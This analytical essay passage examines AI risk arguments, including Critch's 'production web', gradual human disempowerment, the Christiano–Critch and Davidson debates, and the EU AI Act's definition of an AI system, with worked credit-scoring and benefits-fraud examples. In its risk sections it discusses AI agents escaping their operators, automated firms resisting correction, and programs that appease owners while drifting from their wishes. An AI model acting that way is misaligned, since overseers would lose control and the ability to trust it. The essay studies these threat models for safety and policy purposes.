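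Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is compatible with AI systems that can act. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say it would survive rapid progress, even AI that improves itself, because many limits on AI's power lie outside the system. Companies have to reorganise their work, learn what a product does badly and satisfy regulators. They write that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. This makes the thesis hard to refute or support with a list of technical results, but evidence about what happens when people put agents to work can still test it. Narayanan and Kapoor planned to turn their public ranking of AI agents into an early-warning system, and accepted that their claims would be under much more strain if agents crossed its thresholds.

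According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), they also helped write a proposal to measure such agents' reliability separately from their accuracy. An average score can hide the difference. An agent that always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth has the same average score as one with a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each task. A manager can learn which task to keep away from the first agent, but the second will complete all ten without a failure only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). Careful businesses will therefore adopt unreliable agents slowly. This is a good argument about jobs but a weaker one about safety, because careless or hostile users may not mind a failure rate of one in ten.

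In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of slow economic change but not their account of risk. Kapoor and Narayanan reply in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that their argument about slow adoption was never meant to cover misuse, since an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to change how it works. They recommend resilience, which includes finding and fixing weak software in hospitals and power grids and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They prefer this to restricting access to powerful models because they think the most capable open models are only months behind the closed ones.

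This reply implies, though Narayanan and Kapoor don't say so, that an AI agent that had escaped its operators would not have to wait for organisations to adopt it either. They can answer that repaired software keeps out an escaped agent as well as it keeps out a criminal, and in 2025 they did say that the same defences protect against both. Whether that is enough depends on whether defenders can find and repair weaknesses faster than such an agent can exploit them. The history of electricity is no guide to this, because electricity can't search for weaknesses.

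The LessWrong post *AI is not Normal Technology* rejects the whole approach and suggests that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Farrell and Shalizi trace the fear of superintelligence to the science fiction of the 1990s. Both may be right about why people hold these beliefs, but we can't infer from either explanation what an AI agent will do if its operators try to stop it.

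## An economy of firms run by AI systems

A company could hand nearly all its decisions to software and keep only a few human directors. If enough companies did this, they might trade mainly with one another. The software in such an economy would be AI under either definition, and the broad definition also covers the companies and the market between them. The narrow definition excludes organisations made of people, but a company that has dismissed its whole staff is a borderline case, because it consists of little more than programs, machines and a legal registration.

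### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, tells a story of how such an economy might arise. A "multipolar" world has several AI-enabled powers instead of one. Technology companies start selling a "management assistant", a program that reads a company's accounts, messages and workflows and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can also direct their staff. Companies that keep people in charge decide more slowly and fall behind, so their boards come under pressure to buy the software too.

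The most automated companies make deals faster than anyone else, increasingly with each other. Builders, utilities, suppliers of materials and robot-run factories form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. One member develops a program that can write software, including better versions of the management assistant. Within a few years machines replace nearly all the human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

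At first people benefit from this, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. But human-run banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies and leave auditors without a paper trail. Directors can no longer tell whether their companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. Courts are little help, because competition law is concerned with harm to consumers, and consumers are paying low prices. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies go on to use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, none of which their machines need.

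Critch then changes the details, but humanity dies out in every version. In one variant, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow faster until the stricter countries relax theirs. In the quickest variant, programs that hold money and sign contracts by themselves win people over with free houses, then build factories that build more factories. The factories start to spread after little more than a year. Each produces five others a day, so if none ran out of materials, one factory would become about 60 million (6¹⁰) in ten days.

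The stories share what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to run its course regardless of which participants carry out which steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. It doesn't matter who walks in front, and if someone wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else can be easier than persuading one person to leave the group. In the production web, competitive pressure keeps the process going. If a company refuses to automate, its customers move to one that has automated, and the trend continues.

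Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped to develop the idea, explains that we learn more from the roles in such a process, such as producer and consumer, than from the identity of any particular firm. To predict the outcome, one should ask whether there are monopolies, unions or captured regulators. Critch accepts that we can also explain the disaster by listing what each company and program did. He compares the two explanations to chemistry and biology, which both describe the human body correctly. But the two explanations suggest different remedies. One is to give every agent a strong preference against harming people, and the other is to reduce the competitive pressure on all of them.

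Critch wrote all four variants and assumed in each that competition would defeat every attempt to slow down, so their shared ending does not count as four pieces of evidence. He acknowledges that policy researchers have found races to the top as well as to the bottom, and that competition works differently across industries. We can learn from the stories what kind of process to look for, but not how strong the pressure would be.

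### Why institutions have served people so far

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain why such pressure might succeed now when it has not before. They use "alignment" to mean how well a system satisfies what people want, and apply the word to both AI and "societal systems" such as economies, states and cultures. They consider today's societal systems fairly well aligned, though far from perfect. People keep them aligned partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but much of the alignment exists because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate this dependence because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

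Kulveit and colleagues use coffee as an example from the economy. Farmers, hauliers and baristas act mostly in their own interest, but they provide a stranger with coffee because the stranger can pay. Most people can pay because somebody values their work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left others to people. A calculator did the arithmetic, but a person still had to know which sum to do. If AI can do both, most wages could disappear, and with them much of the reason to produce what people want. In one simple model that Kulveit and colleagues reproduce, wages grow at first and then collapse shortly before automation is complete, so good pay in the early years would not prove the argument wrong. They add that people may stop training for jobs they expect to vanish, which would bring the change forward.

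States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rulers built schools and extended political rights partly because they wanted skilled workers and willing armies, and even a dictator has to worry that the police will refuse an order. A government funded by taxes on AI companies that used machines to keep order would have much less reason to worry about its citizens' cooperation. The nearest precedent is the rentier state, which gets its income from oil or similar sources and is often less responsive to its citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that are already strong may survive when the state depends less on its citizens.

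Cultures have needed people too, because ideas spread only if someone adopts them and passes them on. An ideology that destroyed every community that believed in it would disappear with them. That limit would weaken if programs could create and spread ideas among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged from Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Companies trained later models on text that included news stories about Sydney, and users could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model with a few lines of prompting.

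According to the paper, these systems may not keep one another in check, because a remedy in one place can move the problem to another. For example, if a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people could still buy coffee, but they would then depend on the state when it no longer relied on them.

In this argument, the institutions can drift even if every program does what its operator asks. The drift could stop at *relative* disempowerment, in which people are rich but decide very little, or continue to *absolute* disempowerment, in which they can't afford land, energy or food. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds an earlier stage. People will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If the assistants shift the values that the teams' work expresses, the drift could begin while everybody still has a job.

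AI agents can already do a sizeable share of some paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often they complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The effect on employment is less clear. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. The idea that AI could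 replace a great deal of labour is therefore much more plausible than it was a year ago, but this has not yet happened across whole economies. The index also does not test whether programs can decide what to make and for whom, as the production web would require, because freelance projects come with a brief and a customer.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Most writing about existential risk, the risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential, has concentrated on sudden events. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, uses "decisive hypothesis" for the view that AI would cause an existential catastrophe through such an event. The standard example is a superintelligent paperclip maximiser that wipes out humanity. On Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.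 For example, years of fake videos might destroy a country's trust in the news while its banks come to rely on fragile trading software. A cyberattack that the country could once have survived might then bring down both its government and its banks.

Gradual disempowerment is slow too, but it doesn't need a trigger or a collapse. The economy could grow every year while people's influence over it shrank. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point about politics, where people could keep their formal authority after losing any real influence. It counts the loss as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of reversing it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) combines the two ideas. It defines gradual loss of control by weakened resilience and a critical event, but its example is an economy that stops needing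 people. Keeping the ideas separate is better because they call for different precautions. Spare power stations and paper ballots help a society survive a shock, but they wouldn't stop an economy from running smoothly for somebody else's benefit.

### The model, the agent, the firm or the market

Anyone who wants to prevent such an outcome has to decide which system to examine. Suppose a dry valley has 100 units of water a year, of which the town and its farms need 40. Five automated cement companies move in. Each could profitably use 25 units and can outbid the farmers and the town. Each company has an AI agent instructed to buy water as cheaply as possible, and all five agents run on the same model, rented from a developer. Together the companies want 125 units, so they buy all 100 and leave none for the town or its farms.

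If a court closes one company, the other four still take all 100 units and the town still gets nothing. Closing two leaves the town 25 units, and it gets enough only if three close. Limiting each company to 12 units would leave the town the 40 it needs without closing any. This is a small example of a robust agent-agnostic process, because the outcome hardly depends on which companies take part.

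The smallest candidate for "the system" is the model, a trained network that responds to whatever it receives. The town council might rent the same model to write its complaints. The agent is the model together with its instruction, a budget, access to the water exchange and a record of earlier bids. The firm includes the agent but also a factory, a bank account and directors who could change the instruction. The market consists of all five firms, the farmers who sell to them and the rules for trading water. The five premises of the argument for AI risk hold at different levels:

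| | Model | Agent | Firm | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforms opponents in many domains | In skill, but it can't act alone | Only at buying water | Yes, against the town | Only at allocating goods |
| Pursues outcomes consistently | No, it serves whoever uses it | Yes | Yes | It has no goal, but the outcome recurs |
| Outcomes differ from what people want | No | Not from what its owner wants | Yes, for the townspeople | Yes |
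| Gains resources and resists correction | No | It gains water but accepts new orders | Yes, for instance by lobbying | Without a plan, since rivals replace any firm that leaves |
| Nobody can stop it in time | The developer can withdraw it, but firms can rent another | False, since the firm can switch it off | False, since a court can close it | True unless one rule binds every firm |
| Who could be responsible for harm | The developer, if the model is defective | Whoever set its instructions and permissions | The company and perhaps its directors | Nobody, though lawmakers can change the rules |

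No column satisfies all five premises, and taking premises from different columns does not fix that. The levels can legitimately be combined by tracing how they interact. The agents look for water, the firms pay for it, and the market replaces any firm that drops out, so together they dry up the town. This is an argument about the whole arrangement, but it differs from the usual argument because the arrangement has a recurring outcome rather than a goal.

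Critch considered calling an arrangement of this kind an agent, which one could informally define as a process that runs on other agents, cuts across the boundaries between them and keeps working when someone interferes with one of them. He decided that this would cause more confusion than it was worth. A possible reason to agree with him is that a regulator in the valley who thought of the market as an agent might search for its mistaken goal, although the limit of 12 units works without one.

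It is harder to decide who is responsible than to identify the danger. The model worked as its developer promised, and the agents followed their instructions. Each company bought its water legally and could truthfully say that the town would have run dry even if it had bought none. List's remedy for the ferry case, holding the company itself responsible, would not be enough in the valley, because no company made a difference by itself. Lawmakers could instead make every water user pay for what it takes, or make the companies jointly liable for the shortage.

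### Would a loyal assistant let this happen?

In the discussion below Critch's post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked why shareholders would end up dead if each company's programs really served them. He argued that a program acting as a loyal chief executive would explain to the board where things were heading and look for an agreement with the other companies. Christiano thinks a program that keeps its owners content from day to day while drifting further from what they want is a perfect example of misalignment. On this view, the production web is an ordinary alignment failure, and the remedy is to align each program with the people it works for.

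Critch answered that the boards might cause the drift themselves. In his scenario, the program at first checks its decisions with the directors, but the meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it to stop. The program may warn them that it will then understand their wishes less well, but they insist because their rivals have done the same. Every board would prefer that they all slow down, but none can arrange it.

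Critch also treats alignment as a matter of degree. He points out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero (about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴), so decisions that are each almost perfectly aligned could together lead to disaster. This arithmetic applies only if small errors compound and nobody corrects them. A program that reported its errors to its owners would repeatedly interrupt that compounding. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much work it takes to check the decisions. If a few people can review a company's decisions in two days, most boards could keep doing it. If the review takes months, rivals will be tempted to skip it.

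Christiano offered a calculation to show that a small handicap does little damage. Suppose that most investors reinvest 99 per cent of their income, while one group reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on human needs. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, this group's share of it would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction reinvested, the loss is even smaller, at less than a third. But the result changes quickly as the handicap grows:

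| Fraction reinvested by people who also spend on human needs | Part of their original share left after 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|
| 95% | 69% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 50% | 1% |

Christiano is probably right that keeping people alive and comfortable would cost only a tiny part of so rich an economy. Critch was concerned about a different handicap, the time lost to human supervision. If a supervised company grew only half as fast as an unsupervised one, its outcome would be close to the one in the bottom row of the table. Taxes could offset some of this disadvantage, and Christiano noted that they often transfer much more than such differences in saving do.

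Another participant stressed how few governments would have to cooperate. The United States, its allies and China produce a large part of the world's output and dominate the AI industry. They regulate companies for reasons much less serious than preventing extinction, and they have so far avoided nuclear war. Truthful advisers would warn these countries' leaders that the leaders themselves would die too. Critch still personally estimated the chance of a fatal race to the bottom between two or more cultures this century at 10 per cent or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at no more than about 3 per cent.

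Christiano's objection gives rulers and the owners of AI assistants some reason for confidence, but it offers much less to everyone else. In the valley, a loyal agent would warn the cement companies if they were about to lose their water, but it has no instruction to protect the town. A member of Kulveit's group made this point in a later exchange, observing that institutions rather than individuals develop and deploy most AI. A program aligned with a ministry or a company will help that institution, and the institution may serve people less well than it seems to.

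### All of humanity, or most of it?

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) similarly argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either need misaligned AI or end with a few people in control. People who lose their wages do not lose their shares and land. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between copies could push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, or governments could tax the wages heavily. Rich consumers would also still decide which films, news and companions were worth making.

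Davidson finds it especially hard to see how the presidents of the United States and China and the heads of the leading AI companies would lose power if they had truthful advisers. There are few enough of them to negotiate with each other. He guesses that a scenario in which alignment is solved but everyone still loses power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

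Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They cite an essay by Beren Millidge on the English landed aristocracy, which owned a great deal when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This is good evidence that property doesn't guarantee influence in a period of rapid growth, but weak evidence that *all* people could lose their influence, since the entrepreneurs who gained power were also people.

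Davidson worked out a more persuasive version of the argument himself. Hundreds of companies adapt AI systems for sale, and buyers prefer the ones that flatter them and play down distant risks. Some owners let their systems pursue pointless projects of their own because this gives the owners an advantage over their neighbours, and they adopt beliefs that justify it. Honest assistants remain available, but few people want them. Nobody has to seize power in this version, and warnings don't help because people choose to ignore them. It does require AI systems to have aims of their own, so alignment must be good but incomplete. Davidson doubts that alignment would stay incomplete for long, because millions of fast AI researchers would be working on it in the meantime.

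Part of this dispute is about values, so two people who agree on every forecast could still disagree about whether a well-fed population that decides nothing has suffered a catastrophe. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake *not* to hand decisions to aligned AI, since people are often selfish and incompetent. Kulveit and colleagues consider losing influence an enormous loss even if life stays comfortable.

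In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that people would fight back long before these scenarios reached their end. He accuses both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society merely adjusts. In their scenarios, he complains, feedback always makes matters worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. But people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. In the same way, the expectation of very powerful AI could set off strikes, bans or political upheaval before anyone builds it. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity".

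This is a fair criticism of any forecast in which workers lose their jobs and do nothing, but it is less fair to Kulveit and colleagues. They ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. They also expect automated policing to make protest less effective. A general strike is a powerful threat only while employers still need workers, so much depends on when people react. Jedlička doesn't claim that conflict would make things safer, and a violent reaction could itself do great damage.

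### Whether the institutions have to be AI

Neither Critch nor Kulveit's group needs to call a company, a state or a market AI. Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for both programs and institutions, but keep separate names for the two. Separate names help because their most distinctive claim is that every AI system could follow its instructions while the economy drifted away from human interests. With Chalmers's subscripts, every AI₁ (technical system) could be aligned while an AI₂ (optimising process of any kind) was not. If "AI" covered both, the claim would become the contradiction "every AI is aligned but some AI is misaligned".

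The argument does require analysing institutions alongside the software. A developer who tested only the model would find nothing wrong in the valley, and neither would an auditor who checked only whether each agent obeyed its owner. The broad definition can be a useful reminder for both to look further, but the words "firm" and "market" are equally good reminders and are more specific about where to look.

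The remedies also differ by level. Developers can align models and make agents report problems that their owners haven't asked about. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI systems may own, and taxing the revenue these systems generate more heavily as it grows. They regard such limits mostly as stopgaps, because a country that gives up some growth to protect its citizens' influence may lose ground to one that doesn't. Critch would put more research into how automated companies and governments could make binding agreements with one another. The cement companies' boards would need such an agreement to save the town without going out of business.

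A company with no staff is the only case where the label might change the outcome. Its programs are a technical system and it is registered as a company, so a law on AI and a law on companies could both apply to it, imposing different duties and making different people responsible for them.

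## The European Union's legal definition of an AI system

A company run entirely by software would fall under a law on AI only if its programs met that law's definition. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI, imposes duties on "high-risk" ones such as credit scoring, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. Apart from those models, the Act applies only to products that count as "AI systems", so companies and campaigners have argued about the definition since the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in April 2021.

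### From a list of techniques to one verb

According to a European Parliament summary, the European Commission's proposal offered a "single future-proof definition of AI". The definition covered software that was developed using a technique listed in an annex and could produce content, predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. The annex, reproduced in the blog post *Everything is an AI Technique* (Minimize Regret, 2021), had three parts. One was machine learning, in which a program learns from data. Another was logic- and knowledge-based methods, including expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists. The third read "Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods".

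The third part caused most of the problems. A spreadsheet that fits a trend line to last year's sales uses a statistical approach, and a delivery firm's route planner uses search. The law firm Clifford Chance warned in *The New EU Regulation on Artificial Intelligence System* (2021) that the definition could cover almost any business software, even if it had no recognisable AI in it. The blogger agreed that the definition included everything, but thought this was great.

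In December 2022 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, dropped statistics and optimisation from the list. The new definition covered only systems that had "elements of autonomy" and inferred how to achieve their objectives using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based methods (Wilson Sonsini, *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act*, 2022). Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, was still included because the Council's explanatory text listed it as a form of machine learning (Poretschkin, *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, 2026).

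The definition in the final Act does not list techniques. Its wording comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that had defined AI in a 2019 recommendation. The 2019 definition mentioned only "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". O'Shaughnessy pointed out in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* (2022) that this arguably left out programs that generate pictures or text. OECD members approved a revised version in November 2023, just before the EU's negotiators settled their own text (OECD, 2024). The Act also replaced the Commission's "human-defined" objectives with "explicit or implicit objectives". This change matters for arguments about misalignment because a trained system can pursue an objective that nobody wrote down.

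### The seven elements

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divides the definition in Article 3(1) of the AI Act into seven elements. An AI system is "machine-based", which covers hardware and software, and even biological systems if they provide computing capacity. It has some autonomy, meaning independence from human involvement, and a program that calculates a result from manually entered figures has enough. It "may" adapt after deployment, so a program that stops learning once deployed can still qualify. Its objectives can be explicit, such as a cost function to minimise, or implicit in its behaviour. It infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. These outputs can influence physical or virtual surroundings, such as a robot arm or a database.

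Two things that most people would not call AI show how much each element excludes:

| Element | Tax calculator | Supermarket chain |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Yes | No, it consists largely of people |
| Some autonomy | Yes, it does the sum by itself | Yes |
| May adapt (optional) | No, but it need not | Yes |
| Has objectives | Yes | Yes |
| Infers how to generate outputs | No, people wrote every rule | Yes, it learns from its sales |
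| Predictions, decisions or similar outputs | Yes | Yes |
| Outputs can influence surroundings | Yes | Yes |

Only the word "infers" excludes a tax calculator from the EU's definition. A supermarket is excluded only by "machine-based", so the EU has adopted the narrow definition of AI mainly through that adjective. Without it, List and Kuipers could plausibly argue that the Act applied to companies. The adjective would not exempt the programs that run a company with no staff, because those programs are machine-based.

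Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives "infers" two meanings. The first is the process of obtaining outputs, which hardly narrows the definition because every useful program produces outputs. The second is the capability to derive "models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data". This mostly happens while developers are building the system, for example when a spam filter learns from emails that people have labelled as spam or not spam.

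The recital excludes systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons" but includes logic- and knowledge-based systems, whose rules also come from people. The difference between the two is a matter of degree. An expert system can combine rules in ways its developers never listed, for instance by inferring an infection from a fever and then a treatment from the infection. A tax calculator carries out steps in a fixed order, but a long enough tax code also produces combinations that nobody listed.

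### What the Commission left out

The European Commission's guidelines were supposed to settle such cases. The Commission approved a draft on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition began to apply, and formally adopted the text in July. The guidelines name four groups of software that fall outside the definition even though some of them can infer "in a narrow manner".

The first excluded group is systems that improve mathematical optimisation, for example by using a learned shortcut to speed up a weather simulation. Systems for basic data processing are also excluded, such as a database search for everyone who bought a certain product last month. The other exclusions are classical heuristics, which use rules of thumb to find good-enough answers, and simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

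The Commission's example of a classical heuristic is a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions with a formula. This is an odd exclusion, because chess is one of the oldest problems in AI research and such a program meets even the strict definition of an optimiser in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. The guidelines also list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make something AI. One paragraph gives early medical expert systems as a prominent example of AI, but a later one mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". Lawyers at Data Protection Report, in *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), found no obvious logic behind the examples and thought the Commission had magnified the recital's contradiction over human-written rules.

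Some of the Commission's reasons are as puzzling as its examples. It suggests that long-established use may indicate that a system does only basic data processing, and it excludes simple predictors because of their performance. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) objected to both reasons in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) and called the first "bizarre", but both passages remain in the July text. A test based on years of use comes close to writing into law the habit John McCarthy used to complain about, that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more" (quoted in Schuett, *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, 2023).

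### Where this leaves logistic regression

Logistic regression estimates the probability of an event, such as a borrower's default, from several facts about a case:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The x's are the facts, the w's are their weights, and b sets the starting level. People choose the form of the equation and usually which facts to include. The computer then finds the values of b and the weights that best fit past cases. Whether thousands of scoring systems in banks, hospitals and public offices are AI depends on whether this fitting counts as deriving a model from data.

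One paragraph of the guidelines excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation or speed up established methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". The journalist Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, reported that the Commission had excluded systems based on logistic regression. ICCL read the paragraph as excluding regression only when it is used to improve an optimisation method, so the Act would still cover regression used to make decisions about people. Villalobos-Quesada, in *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, thinks the Commission probably meant to exclude tools that speed up regression calculations, not regression itself. The paragraph adds that the excluded models "have the capacity to infer" but do no more than basic data processing, although recital 12 states that the capacity to infer goes beyond basic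 data processing.

A regression used to make decisions about people probably falls within the definition. The Commission's examples of excluded predictors are little more than averages, which give everyone the same answer, whereas a regression's output depends on each person's circumstances. The Commission also counts fraud detection systems trained on labelled transactions as AI, and does not limit this to complex models. And the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use of AI, which would make little sense if the definition excluded the method lenders commonly use for it. But the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

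Poretschkin's five-level scale of inference shows how fine the line between AI and other software could be. At level 0, people fix every rule. At level 1, people choose an equation and data determine its numbers. At level 2, data also determine choices among ready-made options, such as which facts to include. At level 3, data determine the structure itself, such as the branches of a tree of yes-or-no questions. At level 4, as in neural networks, data also determine how the system represents its inputs. He considers levels 3 and 4 certainly AI under the Act, level 0 certainly not, and levels 1 and 2 unclear.

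He then built two credit scorecards from the records of 150,000 borrowers to predict who would fall more than 90 days behind on a payment. Both use logistic regression as the final step. For the first, an algorithm divided incomes and other quantities into bands and picked the most useful variables. For the second, people did both by hand, using tables of past defaults. The algorithm split monthly income into eight bands with boundaries like 3,332.5 and 3,920.5, while the people chose five bands with round-number boundaries.

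The resulting cards are very similar. Both give 8 points to a borrower with no recent payments that were 30 to 59 days late. The first card takes away 13 points for one such payment and 28 for two or more, while the second takes away 14 and 29. Given a random borrower who defaulted and a random one who did not, each card ranks the two correctly about 85 per cent of the time. But the first card is at level 3 because of how its bands were produced, and the second is at level 1.

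If the courts drew the line above level 1, the first card would be a high-risk AI system and the second would be ordinary software. In Poretschkin's view, the first card would still be an AI system if the bank merged two of the algorithm's bands, but not if it redrew all the bands by hand and chose the facts by hand too. A bank could then leave the Act's scope with a few days' clerical work, and its customers would barely notice the change. An inspector would also have to know how a scorecard was developed, which they couldn't tell from the finished card.

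Villalobos-Quesada tried to apply the definition to SPIDeRR, a questionnaire that estimates a person's chance of having a rheumatic disease. Researchers chose the questions, and a logistic regression set the weights. The system clearly has objectives and outputs, but these hardly distinguish it from an appointment scheduler. It inferred its weights during development, but in use it applies a fixed formula that a patient could in principle work out on paper. Villalobos-Quesada couldn't reach a firm conclusion, partly because nobody has explained how much autonomy or inference a system needs, or at which stage it needs them. She has seen researchers respond to the uncertainty by treating simple statistical tools as AI as a precaution. This takes them time and money, and it means a vague definition can be applied to more systems in practice than it would be in court.

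### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, but did not change the definition of an AI system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks every change, shows none to Article 3(1). The regulation did narrow the meaning of "safety component", a term that helps determine when AI inside a product counts as high-risk.

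The guidance does not seem to have changed either. The Commission promised in *Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* to update it as necessary, but Villalobos-Quesada's paper, published in September 2026, still relies on the July 2025 text and calls for clearer guidance.

The main change postponed the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament. Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, includes systems that control access to essential services in this group. The definition already matters for the Act's prohibitions, which have applied since February 2025, but most of the argument about logistic regression will not affect a benefits office, for example, for another year.

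### One claimant, four ways of deciding

Suppose such an office suspends payments when it suspects fraud. It checks whether the claimant's income is irregular, whether they moved house in the past year and whether a document is missing. An experienced inspector writes a points table that gives 3 points for irregular income and 2 for each of the other two facts. A simple program then suspends payments to anyone with 5 points or more.

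A second office trains a logistic regression on past investigations. Training gives a starting level of −4 and weights of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.8. The office suspends everyone whose estimated probability of fraud is above 10 per cent.

| Facts about the claimant | Points | Estimated probability of fraud | Payment suspended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0 | 1.8% | No |
| Moved, or document missing | 2 | 3.9% | No |
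| Irregular income | 3 | 5.7% | No |
| Moved and document missing | 4 | 8.3% | No |
| Irregular income and one other | 5 | 11.9% | Yes |
| All three | 7 | 23.1% | Yes |

The two offices suspend the same people. A third office could train a neural network on the same records and also suspend the same people. Officials in a fourth could follow a rulebook that requires them to suspend a payment if income is irregular and the claimant has either moved or failed to send a document. A cleaner with irregular shifts who moved in March loses her payments in all four offices, although the regression estimates that 88 out of 100 people in her position are honest.

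| | 2021 draft | Final Act | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points table in a program | Arguable, as a very simple expert system | Almost certainly not AI | Not by itself |
| Logistic regression | AI | Unsettled, but probably AI | Not by itself |
| Neural network | AI | AI | Not by itself |
| Officials with a rulebook | Not AI | Not AI | Not by themselves |

The last column has the same answer in every row because all four methods sort claims in a fixed way. Fitting the regression and training the network involved optimisation, but the finished formulas do not steer towards anything. The benefits office might meet the broad definition if it keeps revising its methods to cut spending, whichever of the four it uses. The definition therefore usefully directs attention to the office and its targets, but it gives a legislator no reason to treat the neural network differently from the rulebook.

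The final Act lists decisions about eligibility for public assistance as a high-risk use. From December 2027, the supplier of the neural network will have to manage its risks, check its training data, keep records and make human oversight possible, while the author of the points table will have none of these duties. *How many neurons must a system compute* (2025), published on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, calls this all-or-nothing effect a "regulatory cliff" and favours scrutiny that rises with a system's autonomy and adaptability. But the neural network has no more autonomy than the points table, and neither adapts, so both would receive little scrutiny even though their decisions may leave the cleaner unable to pay her rent.

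The harm from one decision is the same in all four offices, but some wider harms differ. An official who misreads the rulebook affects the claims on one desk, while an error in any of the programs can affect every claim in the country overnight. An official can also notice that the cleaner's "irregular" income comes from a regular job with changing shifts. These are differences between people and software, and have nothing to do with inference. A third difference does depend on the technique. The neural network here uses only three facts, so anyone can list what it does in eight lines, but a real one might use hundreds, and then neither the cleaner nor the office could easily find out why it selected her. Trained systems can also repeat the bias of earlier investigators, who may have looked for fraud mainly among people like her. An inspector can write the same bias into a points table, though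 it is easier to see there.

None of the four comes close to meeting the five premises of the argument for AI risk. The neural network may outperform people at sorting claims, but at nothing else. It applies one rule and wouldn't search for another if that rule stopped working. Its results can differ from what people want, but it can't resist correction, and the office can switch it off in a minute. The cleaner, though, can't stop it in time if her appeal takes six months and her landlord waits only two. A warning before suspension, reasons she can dispute, a quick appeal and a higher threshold would all help her, whether or not the software is AI. If the second office raised its threshold to 20 per cent, it would suspend only claimants to whom all three facts apply.

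### Schuett's case against defining AI at all

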